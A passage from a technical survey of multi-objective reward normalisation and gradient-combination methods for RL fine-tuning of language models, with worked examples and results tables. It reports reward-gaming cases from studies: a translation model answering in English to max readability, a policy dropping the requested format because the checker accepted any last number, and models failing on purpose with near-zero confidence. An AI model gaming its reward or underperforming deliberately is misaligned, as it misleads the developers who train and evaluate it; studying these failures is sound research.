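GRPO standardises the total reward within each group. In this example, the four replies about the locked car are a group of four rollouts, and helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights. The table gives the replies' advantages under GRPO, under GRPO with every helpfulness score multiplied by ten, and under decoupled normalisation, which standardises each objective's scores separately and then adds them.

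| Response | GRPO | GRPO, helpfulness × 10 | Decoupled, with either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full method) | +0.76 | +1.59 | +0.42 |
| B (balanced) | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| C (refusal) | +0.76 | −1.08 | +0.42 |
| D (muddled) | −1.68 | −0.56 | −0.93 |

With the original scores, A and C tie. Widening the helpfulness scale tenfold drops C from joint first to last, so training would now push the policy away from refusing, even though the priorities haven't changed. Decoupled normalisation isn't affected, because dividing by the spread cancels the factor of ten. The decoupled column is the first column multiplied by 0.56, because helpfulness and harmlessness happen to have the same spread in this group and standardising divides both by the same number. Decoupling changes the direction of a prompt's update only when the spreads differ.

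GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the total rewards changes only how much each prompt counts, but that can undo a developer's choice of weights. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of w, and on some easy problem every rollout is correct and half are short. The short rollouts total 1 + w and the others total 1, so the standard deviation is w/2 and the advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive w. A developer who sets w to 0.1 to make brevity a minor concern therefore still gets full-sized updates for brevity wherever correctness doesn't vary.

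### Standardising each reward separately

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward correlates with GRPO's advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the answer is σ_k/σ, the reward's own standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the first. Their method, multi-objective GRPO, replaces the advantage with

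A_i = Σ_k (r_{i,k} − mean_k) / std_k,

using the mean and standard deviation of objective k over the group. Every correlation then becomes 1/√d, where d is the number of objectives, which is 0.71 for two. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it no longer has any effect.

Three small language models were trained with GRPO and with MO-GRPO to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, so GRPO optimised mainly for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. In one case it returned a simple English paraphrase, which got a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6 per cent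 of the time, against 68.8 per cent for the version trained with MO-GRPO. The other two models improved under both methods, but more under MO-GRPO, whose translations were preferred 76.8 per cent of the time for one model and 88.8 per cent for the other, against 66.0 and 53.0 per cent under GRPO.

The 88.8 per cent is a little strange, because that model's accuracy score stayed at 0.67 and its readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The judge must have responded to something that neither reward measures. The GRPO runs used unweighted sums, so they don't show whether a smaller hand-picked weight on readability would have worked as well.

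A simpler experiment shows that dividing by the spread helps when a reward has too much influence and most of its spread is noise. Ichihara and colleagues gave an agent 50 options and three rewards, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second. GRPO followed the noisiest reward and was slow to learn the others or failed to learn them, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The objectives didn't really conflict, since all three rewards favoured the same option on average. GRPO struggled because noise in the first reward outweighed the other two rewards.

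### GDPO

Liu and colleagues, at Nvidia, take the same first step in GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), then add weights and a second normalisation:

1. Standardise each reward within its group: A_{i,k} = (r_{i,k} − mean_k) / std_k.
2. Take the weighted sum: S_i = Σ_k w_k A_{i,k}.
3. Standardise S_i over the whole batch of prompts, which gives the advantage for the update.

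The third step stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge. It also preserves the effect of the weights on prompts where only one reward varies, because it divides every prompt's advantages by the same number. In the example with the easy problem, the brevity advantages are +w and −w before the batch step, so a small w makes that prompt count for less.

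Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with an example of two rollouts, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the second rollout earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, while GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41. They argue that GDPO is right here because satisfying two objectives should send a stronger signal than satisfying one.

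However, subtracting the mean and skipping the division also produces this difference, so decoupling isn't its cause. The advantages are then −0.5 and +0.5 in the first case and −1 and +1 in the second, which are GDPO's values divided by √2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that skipping the division separates these cases, but reply that with more rollouts or more rewards it yields far fewer distinct sets of advantages than GDPO does. The number of distinct sets is weak evidence that the advantages are good, though, since adding random noise to the rewards would also raise it.

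Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in their example with three rollouts, but it doesn't if the rewards have equal weights. The rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of zero. GDPO normalises the rewards separately, which gives (+0.58, +0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, +1.15), but with equal weights these add up to zero for every rollout.

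Decoupling can give different advantages to rollouts with equal totals when the rewards have different standard deviations. Suppose one rollout of four earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and the last earns neither. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives the first three rollouts +0.58 each (now with the population standard deviation). Decoupling gives +0.73 to the rollout that earned the first reward and +0.42 to each of the two that earned the second. A reward of 0 or 1 that a share p of the group earns has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Standardising therefore multiplies it by 2 when half the group earns it and by about 4.1 when one rollout in 16 does. The multiplier is also about 4.1 when 15 rollouts in 16 earn it, so decoupling amplifies rare failures as much as rare successes.

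### Results on tools, mathematics and code

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 examples, with the format and correctness rewards described earlier. They sampled four rollouts per prompt, trained for 100 steps and repeated each run five times. The test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right tools with the right arguments. These are the averages for the smaller model:

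| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The larger model gained less from GDPO, with accuracy rising from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent and correct format from 81.6 to 82.2.

The variant without the standard deviation is the most informative. Its correctness reward rose about as high as GDPO's during training, but it never learned the format in any of the five runs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific cause may be the difference in the rewards' ranges. By the linear identity, subtracting only the means is equivalent to using a fixed weighted sum, in which correctness has six times the range of format. GRPO has the same imbalance within a prompt, but its division enlarges the updates from prompts where only the format varies.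 Without the division, those prompts contribute very little. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a run with the format weight raised to 6 would be an easy check.

In mathematics, the two rewards had the same scale: an answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a hard competition for school students, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

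| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, though neither matched the untrained models' accuracy. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and had higher accuracy in ten, with one tie. For the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

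The better length control is expected from the arithmetic. Nearly every answer was soon within the limit, so in a typical group where the length reward varied at all, perhaps one answer in 16 was too long. Standardising multiplies the length reward by 4.1 in such a group, but multiplies the correctness reward by only 2 if half the answers are right, so GDPO in effect gave brevity about twice the weight of correctness. This weighting doesn't explain the higher accuracy, and makes it more surprising.

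The coding experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the share of tests passed and a length reward, with or without a third reward for code that runs without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rate was higher on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With three, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers, by 2.7 to 4.1 points, and fewer failing programs, by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

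### What a weight means after normalisation

Olaleye and colleagues derived effective weights of w_k/σ_k(x), where σ_k(x) is the standard deviation of reward k among the policy's answers to prompt x. If correctness has a weight of 1 and length has a weight of 0.3, one standard deviation of length reward counts as much as 0.3 standard deviations of correctness reward, rather than one unit counting as much as 0.3 units. The trade-off between raw units shifts during training because the standard deviations change with the policy.

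Correlation between rewards changes the effect of the weights as well. If ρ_jk is the correlation between standardised rewards j and k, then the covariance of the weighted sum with reward k is

w_k + Σ_{j≠k} w_j ρ_jk.

Overlapping objectives get extra weight. If two of three equally weighted, standardised rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, their covariances with the sum are 1.9, 1.9 and 1. A plain sum has the same problem, and decoupling doesn't remove it. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, covariance terms made up 34 per cent of the variance of the standardised sum with two rewards and 57 per cent with four.

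Whether correlation between rewards needs correcting depends on what the developer meant by the weights. If the weights apply to the raw rewards, the target is the weighted sum of the rewards' averages, and no correction is needed. Olaleye and colleagues explored the other reading, in which the weights apply to what remains after separating out the variation the rewards share. Their method, WAS-PO (whitened advantage summation policy optimisation), multiplies the vector of standardised rewards by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the rewards' correlation matrix. This step, called whitening, produces uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original rewards. WAS-PO then adds these components using the chosen weights.

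Whitening can turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the method gives the lighter reward a negative weight exactly when the correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold correlation is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the two standardised rewards become +2.94 and −2.01. This happens because once the heavier reward has accounted for nearly everything the two share, the rest of the lighter one is mostly the difference between them.

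This happened in a run on school mathematics. One reward was for a correct answer, and the other, weighted 0.3, was for a correct answer in the requested format. The correlation started at about 0.98. Over 500 steps the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising. The policy had learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, which was easy because the answer checker accepted the last number in the text.

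On tool calling, WAS-PO reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs with three rewards and all three runs with four, by nearly 4 per cent on average. The gain did not carry over to new prompts, where WAS-PO's accuracy was 43.8 per cent against GDPO's 44.6 with three rewards, and about 3 points lower than GDPO's with four. WAS-PO also standardises over the batch, whereas GDPO standardises within each prompt, so the gain in training reward may not come from whitening. Olaleye and colleagues advise against using WAS-PO to improve held-out accuracy. They suggest merging near-duplicate rewards, which is simpler and can't reverse anything.

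Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use correlations more cautiously. They start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so rewards with large scales dominate GRPO's divisor. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / √(Σ_j Σ_k ρ_jk).

The numerator is still the ordinary centred total, so on any one prompt the reward part of the update points in the same direction as GRPO's, as Hu and colleagues prove, and differs only in size. The reward vector affects how much each prompt counts, but not the balance between objectives within it. If only one reward varies in a group, the divisor is 1, and if seven rewards rise and fall together, it is 7. One weakness is that when two rewards of different sizes move in exactly opposite directions and nothing else varies, the correlations sum to zero and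 the advantages become enormous.

Hu and colleagues trained coding models on seven rewards, from valid syntax to running speed. CorrGRPO had the best average pass rate over four benchmarks at every model size, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Its largest gain was on 228 LeetCode problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1 per cent, against 15.8 for GRPO and 16.2 for GDPO. CorrGRPO therefore did better than GDPO even though only GDPO rebalances the rewards on each prompt. But CorrGRPO also gives more influence to prompts with widely spread rewards, as a method that only subtracts the mean would. The coding comparison has no run with such a method, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the correlations.

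### Objectives that are nearly mastered

Once a policy has nearly mastered an objective, the remaining differences in its scores may be mostly noise, and standardising enlarges them to the same scale as differences on other objectives. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four rollouts. On a reward that the policy has nearly maximised, rollout 1 scores 0.05 below average and rollout 2 scores 0.05 above it. On a reward that the policy is still learning, only rollout 1 succeeds. Standardising turns the small differences into −1.41 and +1.41 and the success into +1.73. The totals are about +0.32 for rollout 1 and +0.84 for rollout 2, so training favours rollout 2 because of noise, even though only rollout 1 succeeded on the second reward.

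Something similar may have happened in Olaleye and colleagues' experiments. Their length reward lay between 0.61 and 0.76 for any answer with a positive accuracy score. When all four answers to a prompt had positive accuracy scores, GDPO scaled up any small differences in length reward until they had the same spread as accuracy.

Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean. For a reward of 0 or 1, this is 2 when a fifth of the rollouts earn it and 0.23 when 95 per cent do. When SAW is used with GDPO and the spread within each group roughly matches the spread over the batch, the standard deviations cancel, and raw reward k gets a weight proportional to 1/mean_k. The gradient of the sum of the logarithms of the average rewards has the same weights.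 SAW with GDPO is then close to an average-first rule with diminishing returns, in which the same proportional gain counts equally on a weak objective and a strong one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress directly. Their saturation s_k is the batch's average reward as a share of the distance from the lowest possible score to the highest, and the weight becomes

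w_k (1 − s_k)^γ.

Setting γ to zero reduces the method to GDPO, and larger values shift training more strongly towards objectives with room to improve. Even a small γ can reverse the sign of a rollout's advantage. For example, GDPO reinforces a rollout with standardised scores of +1.5 for format and −1 for correctness. If format is 95 per cent saturated and correctness 40 per cent, the rollout's advantage under Wang and colleagues' formula turns negative once γ exceeds ln(1.5)/ln(0.6/0.05), or about 0.16.

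In the clearest experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to be correct and brief, with two or three runs per method. Results are averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation weighting (γ = 0.75) | 49.9% | 856 |

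GDPO recovered most of the accuracy that GRPO had lost, but it also cut the answers to little more than half the length of GRPO's. The two adaptive methods stopped pushing for brevity earlier and kept the accuracy. Saturation weighting beat SAW by 2.5 points at the same length, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. In separate tests with a single run per setting, saturation weighting was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often in ten of them. By design, it gains accuracy by accepting a little less of the reward that was already high.

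Both rules need scores with a meaningful zero or known limits. Adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation without changing which answers are better, and saturation is undefined for a score without a maximum. Verifiable rewards and ratings meet these requirements, but Bradley–Terry scores don't, so a developer would have to choose a reference point for them first. A reward also may not be able to reach its maximum. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, it may stall at 90 per cent, and the saturation rule will keep counting the remaining 10 per cent as room for improvement.

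### GDPO in other people's experiments

Several of these papers include both GRPO and GDPO as baselines, so they are a fairer test of GDPO than the paper that introduced it. In the table below, the held-out tool-calling results come from Olaleye and colleagues, the leaderboard and summarisation results from He and colleagues, the coding results from Hu and colleagues, and the last row from Wang and colleagues.

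| Test | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tool calls, two rewards | 1.5B | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| Held-out tool calls, three rewards | 1.5B | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Held-out tool calls, four rewards | 1.5B | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Tool-calling leaderboard | 1.5B | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool-calling leaderboard | 3B | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Summarisation, judge's score out of 20 | 1.5B | 18.2 | 18.8 |
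| Coding, average of four benchmarks | 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Coding, average of four benchmarks | 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Coding, average of four benchmarks | 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Coding, average of four benchmarks | 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Short mathematical reasoning | 7B | 33.2% | 42.6% |

Most of these differences are too small to matter, and GDPO has a large lead in only two rows. In one, tool calls with three rewards, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 7.6 points for GRPO and 1.2 for GDPO, so the gap may reflect a few bad runs. Both rows combine a length reward with accuracy, but so does the row for tool calls with four rewards, where the methods tie. These results suggest that GDPO protects against some failures of GRPO and otherwise performs about the same.

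*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book built around failed training runs, reports less favourable results. Verma trained a search agent with 4 billion parameters on five scores: correctness, grounding in the retrieved text, and penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Four attempts to standardise the scores separately all did worse than a single combined reward. The first attempt failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma calls the method GDPO and describes it as separate from Nvidia's, but the two share the central step.

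The trouble with standardising the rewards separately more likely comes from cost being a penalty than from correlation, which Verma blames. Searching well grounds the answer but also raises the cost, and standardising can make the penalty as strong as the reward for being right. Verma argues that correctness, grounding and cost rise together, so standardising them separately produces contradictory updates, but rewards that rise together reinforce each other. Dilution may also have contributed. By Ichihara and colleagues' result, each of five uncorrelated rewards with equal weights has a correlation of only 0.45 with the total. The evidence is thin because one run crashed for lack of memory, the log has no scores for two others, and the combined reward that performed best also had a gate.

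### Gates

Neither kind of normalisation solves the problem of one objective being much easier than the others. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs with the smallest model, the policy reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. In their runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

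Writing less is a single habit that earns the length reward on every prompt, whereas correctness requires solving each problem. A lower weight on length makes the policy learn this habit more slowly, but the habit is so easy that the policy still learns it early in the run. Hard prompts also add to the problem, because when every answer in a group is wrong, correctness doesn't vary and only the length reward affects the update. Under GRPO, the weight on length then cancels, as it did on the easy problem where every answer was right. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which is meant to drop prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, so this effect probably explains little of their result. It matters more in runs without such a filter.

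A gate removes the easy reward from answers that fail on the hard one. With a threshold of t on reward l, reward k becomes

r̃_k = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues paid the length reward only for correct answers. With equal weights and no gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With the gate, the short wrong answer scores 0, and a group of wrong answers gives no signal about length at all. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

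| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With the gate, GDPO beat the untrained model on AIME while still removing most of the overlong answers. GRPO gained 3 points on AIME from the gate but nothing on average, and it lost much more of its length control than GDPO did. The gate also made the weights work as a developer would expect. Lowering the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of overlong answers under both methods.

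A gate is a response-first rule, so by itself it doesn't require a reward vector during training. If correctness c and brevity ℓ are both 0 or 1, the gated total is the scalar c + w·c·ℓ. The vector matters only if the developer then normalises the parts separately. A gated reward correlates strongly with the reward that gates it, and GDPO gives larger advantages to prompts where both rewards vary together than to prompts where only brevity varies. GRPO gives both kinds of prompt advantages of the same size. This difference shifts GDPO's training towards correctness and may partly explain why GDPO gained more from the gate.

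Verma's search agent was first trained without a gate, on a plain weighted sum of its five scores. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50 and 88 per cent of answers looked grounded, but between steps 500 and 1,000 the share of held-out questions it answered correctly fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The run collapsed at about step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were being cut off and doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again.

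The replacement was a smooth gate. With correctness measured by an F1 score, the reward became

F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (the other four scores combined),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The factor F1 · σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. A hard threshold would ignore the difference between a hopeless answer and one that just misses, while this version rewards good searching a little more as the answer improves. Verma reports that the agent stopped trading correctness for the other scores.

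A large enough weight on correctness would also rank every right answer above every wrong one, so Verma's claim that no choice of weights could have fixed the plain sum is too strong. But even with that weight, when every rollout for a question is wrong, only the other scores vary, and GRPO would scale them up to full size. The gate prevents this by removing those scores on such questions.

That protection has a drawback when the gated terms include penalties, because a completely wrong answer then receives no penalty for flooding the search tool with queries. A developer could leave the penalties outside the gate, but the policy might then learn to search less on hard questions. If the policy almost never gets a problem right, a gated reward also gives it almost nothing to learn from, so the gate works best on problems the policy can already solve some of the time.

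## Separate critics, token credit and gradients

Normalising and gating change the scores before training uses them to compute an update. A developer can also keep the objectives separate later in that computation, in the critic that supplies the baseline, the choice of which tokens each reward affects, or the gradients.

### One critic output per objective

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, give PPO's critic one output per objective, so output V_k predicts only the reward still to come on objective k. Leaving out discounting, the advantage of a token on objective k is about

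A_k = r_k + V_k(after the token) − V_k(before it),

where r_k is any reward paid at that token. Suppose that partway through an answer the critic predicts 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, and that after the next word it predicts 0.7 and 0.5. The word's advantages are +0.1 and −0.3. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, they add up to −0.1. A single critic trained on the weighted total would predict 0.7 before the word and 0.6 after it, which also gives −0.1.

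Under a fixed linear sum of rewards, accurate separate critics give the same result as one accurate critic trained on the total, because the value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the values. Learned critics make errors, and a network trained to predict several rewards may develop different internal features from one trained on their total, so the quality of the estimates can differ a little in real runs, although the goal is the same.

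Separate outputs are more useful when the weights change during training, as they do with a Lagrangian multiplier. A single critic has to relearn the value of the weighted total after every change, whereas separate predictions only need to be summed again with the new weights. Separate outputs are also necessary when a later step does something other than add the advantages, which is why Tan and colleagues use them.

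### Sending each reward to its own tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, even if a reward concerns only one sentence. Fine-grained RLHF, a method from 2023, was an early attempt to tie feedback to specific parts of a response. It used separate reward models for irrelevant text, factual errors and missing information, and assigned each score to the end of the span it covered. A factual error in the third sentence therefore didn't count against the fourth. But the weighted scores were still combined into one number per token, which an ordinary critic can handle. The method benefited from locating faults, and that doesn't require keeping the objectives separate after each score has been assigned to a token.

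In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward for the solution is c, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for the stated confidence is −(q − c)². The method computes a separate advantage from each reward and applies it only to the tokens in the corresponding block, either the solution or the confidence statement.

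An ordinary policy gradient credits a token with every reward that comes after it, so the solution would also get credit or blame for the confidence score. Blockwise estimation cuts that link, and this can change what the model learns. Suppose the model has a chance p of solving a problem, knows it, and reports q = p. With a single reward of c − (q − c)², it expects p² from trying. It expects 0 from giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, so trying is always at least as good. Now replace the squared error with the log-likelihood, log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Trying is then worth

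p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is −0.19 when p = 0.5 and stays negative until p reaches about 0.65. On harder problems, failing on purpose pays better. Pavlenko and colleagues saw this happen: with the log-likelihood inside a single reward, training frequently ended with a model that refused to answer and reported extremely low confidence. With blockwise advantages, the solution tokens have no such incentive, and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.7 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

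The confidence block needs a different baseline from the solution block, because each confidence report follows a different solution. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with 0.8 and 0.5. Their confidence rewards are −0.01, −0.16, −0.64 and −0.25, with a mean of −0.265. Against that mean, the underconfident 0.6 gets a positive advantage only because it followed a correct solution. Pavlenko and colleagues instead use separate means for correct and wrong rollouts. The four advantages become +0.075, −0.075, −0.195 and +0.195, so training favours higher confidence after right answers and lower confidence after wrong ones. This baseline came closer than the group mean or the batch mean to a compute-intensive estimate from 32 fresh confidence reports per solution.

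The main comparison is with RLCR, an earlier method that uses the single reward c − (q − c)². Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on MATH500.

| Training | Accuracy, 3B model | Calibration error, 3B | Accuracy, 7B model | Calibration error, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR (single reward) | 68.7% | 0.059 | 75.0% | 0.043 |
| Blockwise, group mean | 66.4% | 0.069 | 72.7% | 0.020 |
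| Blockwise, split by correctness | 67.9% | 0.030 | 75.1% | 0.032 |

On much harder competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model was better calibrated under RLCR (0.092 against 0.126). A well-chosen scalar reward therefore does about as well here as separate blocks. The advantage of separate blocks is that the developer doesn't have to find a scalar reward that avoids creating a perverse incentive.

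The method needs clear boundaries between blocks, and enough right and wrong answers in each group to form both averages. It also assumes that the early tokens should get no credit for the later reward. That is reasonable for a solution followed by a confidence report, but a mistake for a plan followed by code, because a good plan leads to working code.

### When gradients conflict

Most responses can't be split into blocks that each correspond to one objective, since the same sentence can be both helpful and harmful. Developers can still compute a separate gradient for each objective and choose how to combine them. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means a small step along either one makes the other objective worse.

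In a model with only two parameters, the helpfulness gradient might be g_h = (3, 0) and the harmlessness gradient g_s = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3, so they conflict, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.71. Their plain sum is (2, 1), whose inner product with g_s is −1, so a step in that direction lowers harmlessness.

PCGrad, a method from 2020 for training one network on several tasks, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

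g_h′ = g_h − (g_h · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s = (1.5, 1.5)

g_s′ = g_s − (g_h · g_s / ‖g_h‖²) g_h = (0, 1)

The update is their sum, (1.5, 2.5), which improves both objectives. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), published by Désidéri in 2012, instead looks for the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the gradients:

minimise ‖Σ_k α_k g_k‖², with α_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k α_k = 1.

Here the weights are 5/17 on helpfulness and 12/17 on harmlessness, and the result is about (0.18, 0.71). The table compares these rules and two variants described below. The last two columns show how fast each objective improves along the update. The updates have different lengths, so only the signs and ratios are comparable.

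| Rule | Weight on g_h | Weight on g_s | Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | +6 | −1 |
| PCGrad | 1.33 | 2.5 | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | +1 |
| One-sided projection, harmlessness first | 1 | 2.5 | (0.5, 2.5) | +1.5 | +2 |
| MGDA | 0.29 | 0.71 | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| GAPO (p = 1) | 0.17 | 0.35 | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.44 | +0.21 |

Every row is a weighted sum of the same two gradients. For every rule except the plain sum, the weights are recalculated at each step from the gradients' lengths and the angle between them.

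### GAPO

MGDA improves every objective at the same rate, as the table shows, so an objective with little left to gain slows the others. The shortest average also leans towards the shortest gradient, which often belongs to an objective that is nearly fully trained. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore divide each gradient by its length raised to a power p before solving MGDA's problem. They prove that the resulting direction still improves every objective if any direction does, at rates proportional to the gradients' lengths raised to the power p. In the example, with p = 1, helpfulness improves 2.1 times as fast as harmlessness because its gradient is 2.1 times as long.

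Storing a full gradient for every objective takes as much memory as several copies of the model. Li and colleagues save that memory by using only the last layer's gradients. The proof covers only the parameters whose gradients enter the calculation, so in practice it doesn't guarantee that the objectives agree in the rest of the network.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. These are the average scores on that project's test prompts, as judged by the same two models:

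| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Responses scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO (p = 1) | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO (p = 2) | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

GAPO beat MGDA on both scores, and on a separate set of prompts GPT-4o also rated the p = 1 version above Safe RLHF. But the comparison with Safe RLHF isn't quite fair. The starting model already nearly met Safe RLHF's limit on harm, and Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier therefore fell quickly and training stopped pushing to reduce harm further. Constraints are meant to work this way, so a stricter limit would have been a better test.

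A second version, P-GAPO, lets a user set the trade-off. It scales every gradient to length 1 and adds them with the user's weights, without solving the optimization problem that MGDA requires. It did better than ordinary weighted sums of rewards in most cases with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse with 0.2 and 0.8. When two gradients point in opposite directions, the update follows the one with the larger weight, even if it was much shorter before scaling. With exact gradients, a weight of 0.6 would eventually push the policy as far towards that objective as a weight of 0.8. Noise in the gradients and a limited number of steps probably prevent this in practice.

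### Where gradient methods stop

A policy is Pareto-stationary if no small change to its parameters improves every objective at once. MGDA's shortest vector is zero at such a point, so training stops. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary when the objectives are smooth. But a Pareto-stationary policy may not be Pareto-optimal, because a larger change might still improve every objective.

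A Pareto-optimal stopping point may still be a poor one. Suppose a policy answers the locked-car question with either the full explanation (A) or the refusal (C), and gives A with probability p. Its average helpfulness is 0.1 + 0.8p and its average harmlessness is 0.9 − 0.8p. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the two gradients are exactly opposite at every p. MGDA, PCGrad and GAPO all return zero, so a model that starts out refusing 90 per cent of the time continues to do so. A weighted sum with 0.6 on helpfulness would move it towards A. The three methods stop when no direction improves both rewards, but the trade-off they reach depends on where training began and may not be one anyone wants.

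Tan and colleagues also object to stopping there, for a different reason. They argue that a better policy may lie across a "valley" where one objective temporarily gets worse, and that methods that forbid any loss get trapped before it. They test for a trap by checking whether the other objectives could improve if one were allowed to fall. But with two objectives, every mixture of A and C passes this test, because helpfulness can always rise if harmlessness falls. These mixtures are all Pareto-optimal, so the test doesn't separate traps from ordinary trade-offs.

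### Rules that act on conflicting advantages

Some methods avoid computing separate gradients by checking for disagreement among the advantages of a single response. For example, a response might have advantages of +0.4 on helpfulness and −0.6 on harmlessness, each with a weight of 0.5. The methods differ in how they handle such disagreement.

| Rule | Resulting advantage | Effect on the response |
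|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.1 | slightly less likely |
| GD²PO, strict version | 0 | ignored |
| PAMA | 0 | ignored |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | +0.2 | more likely |

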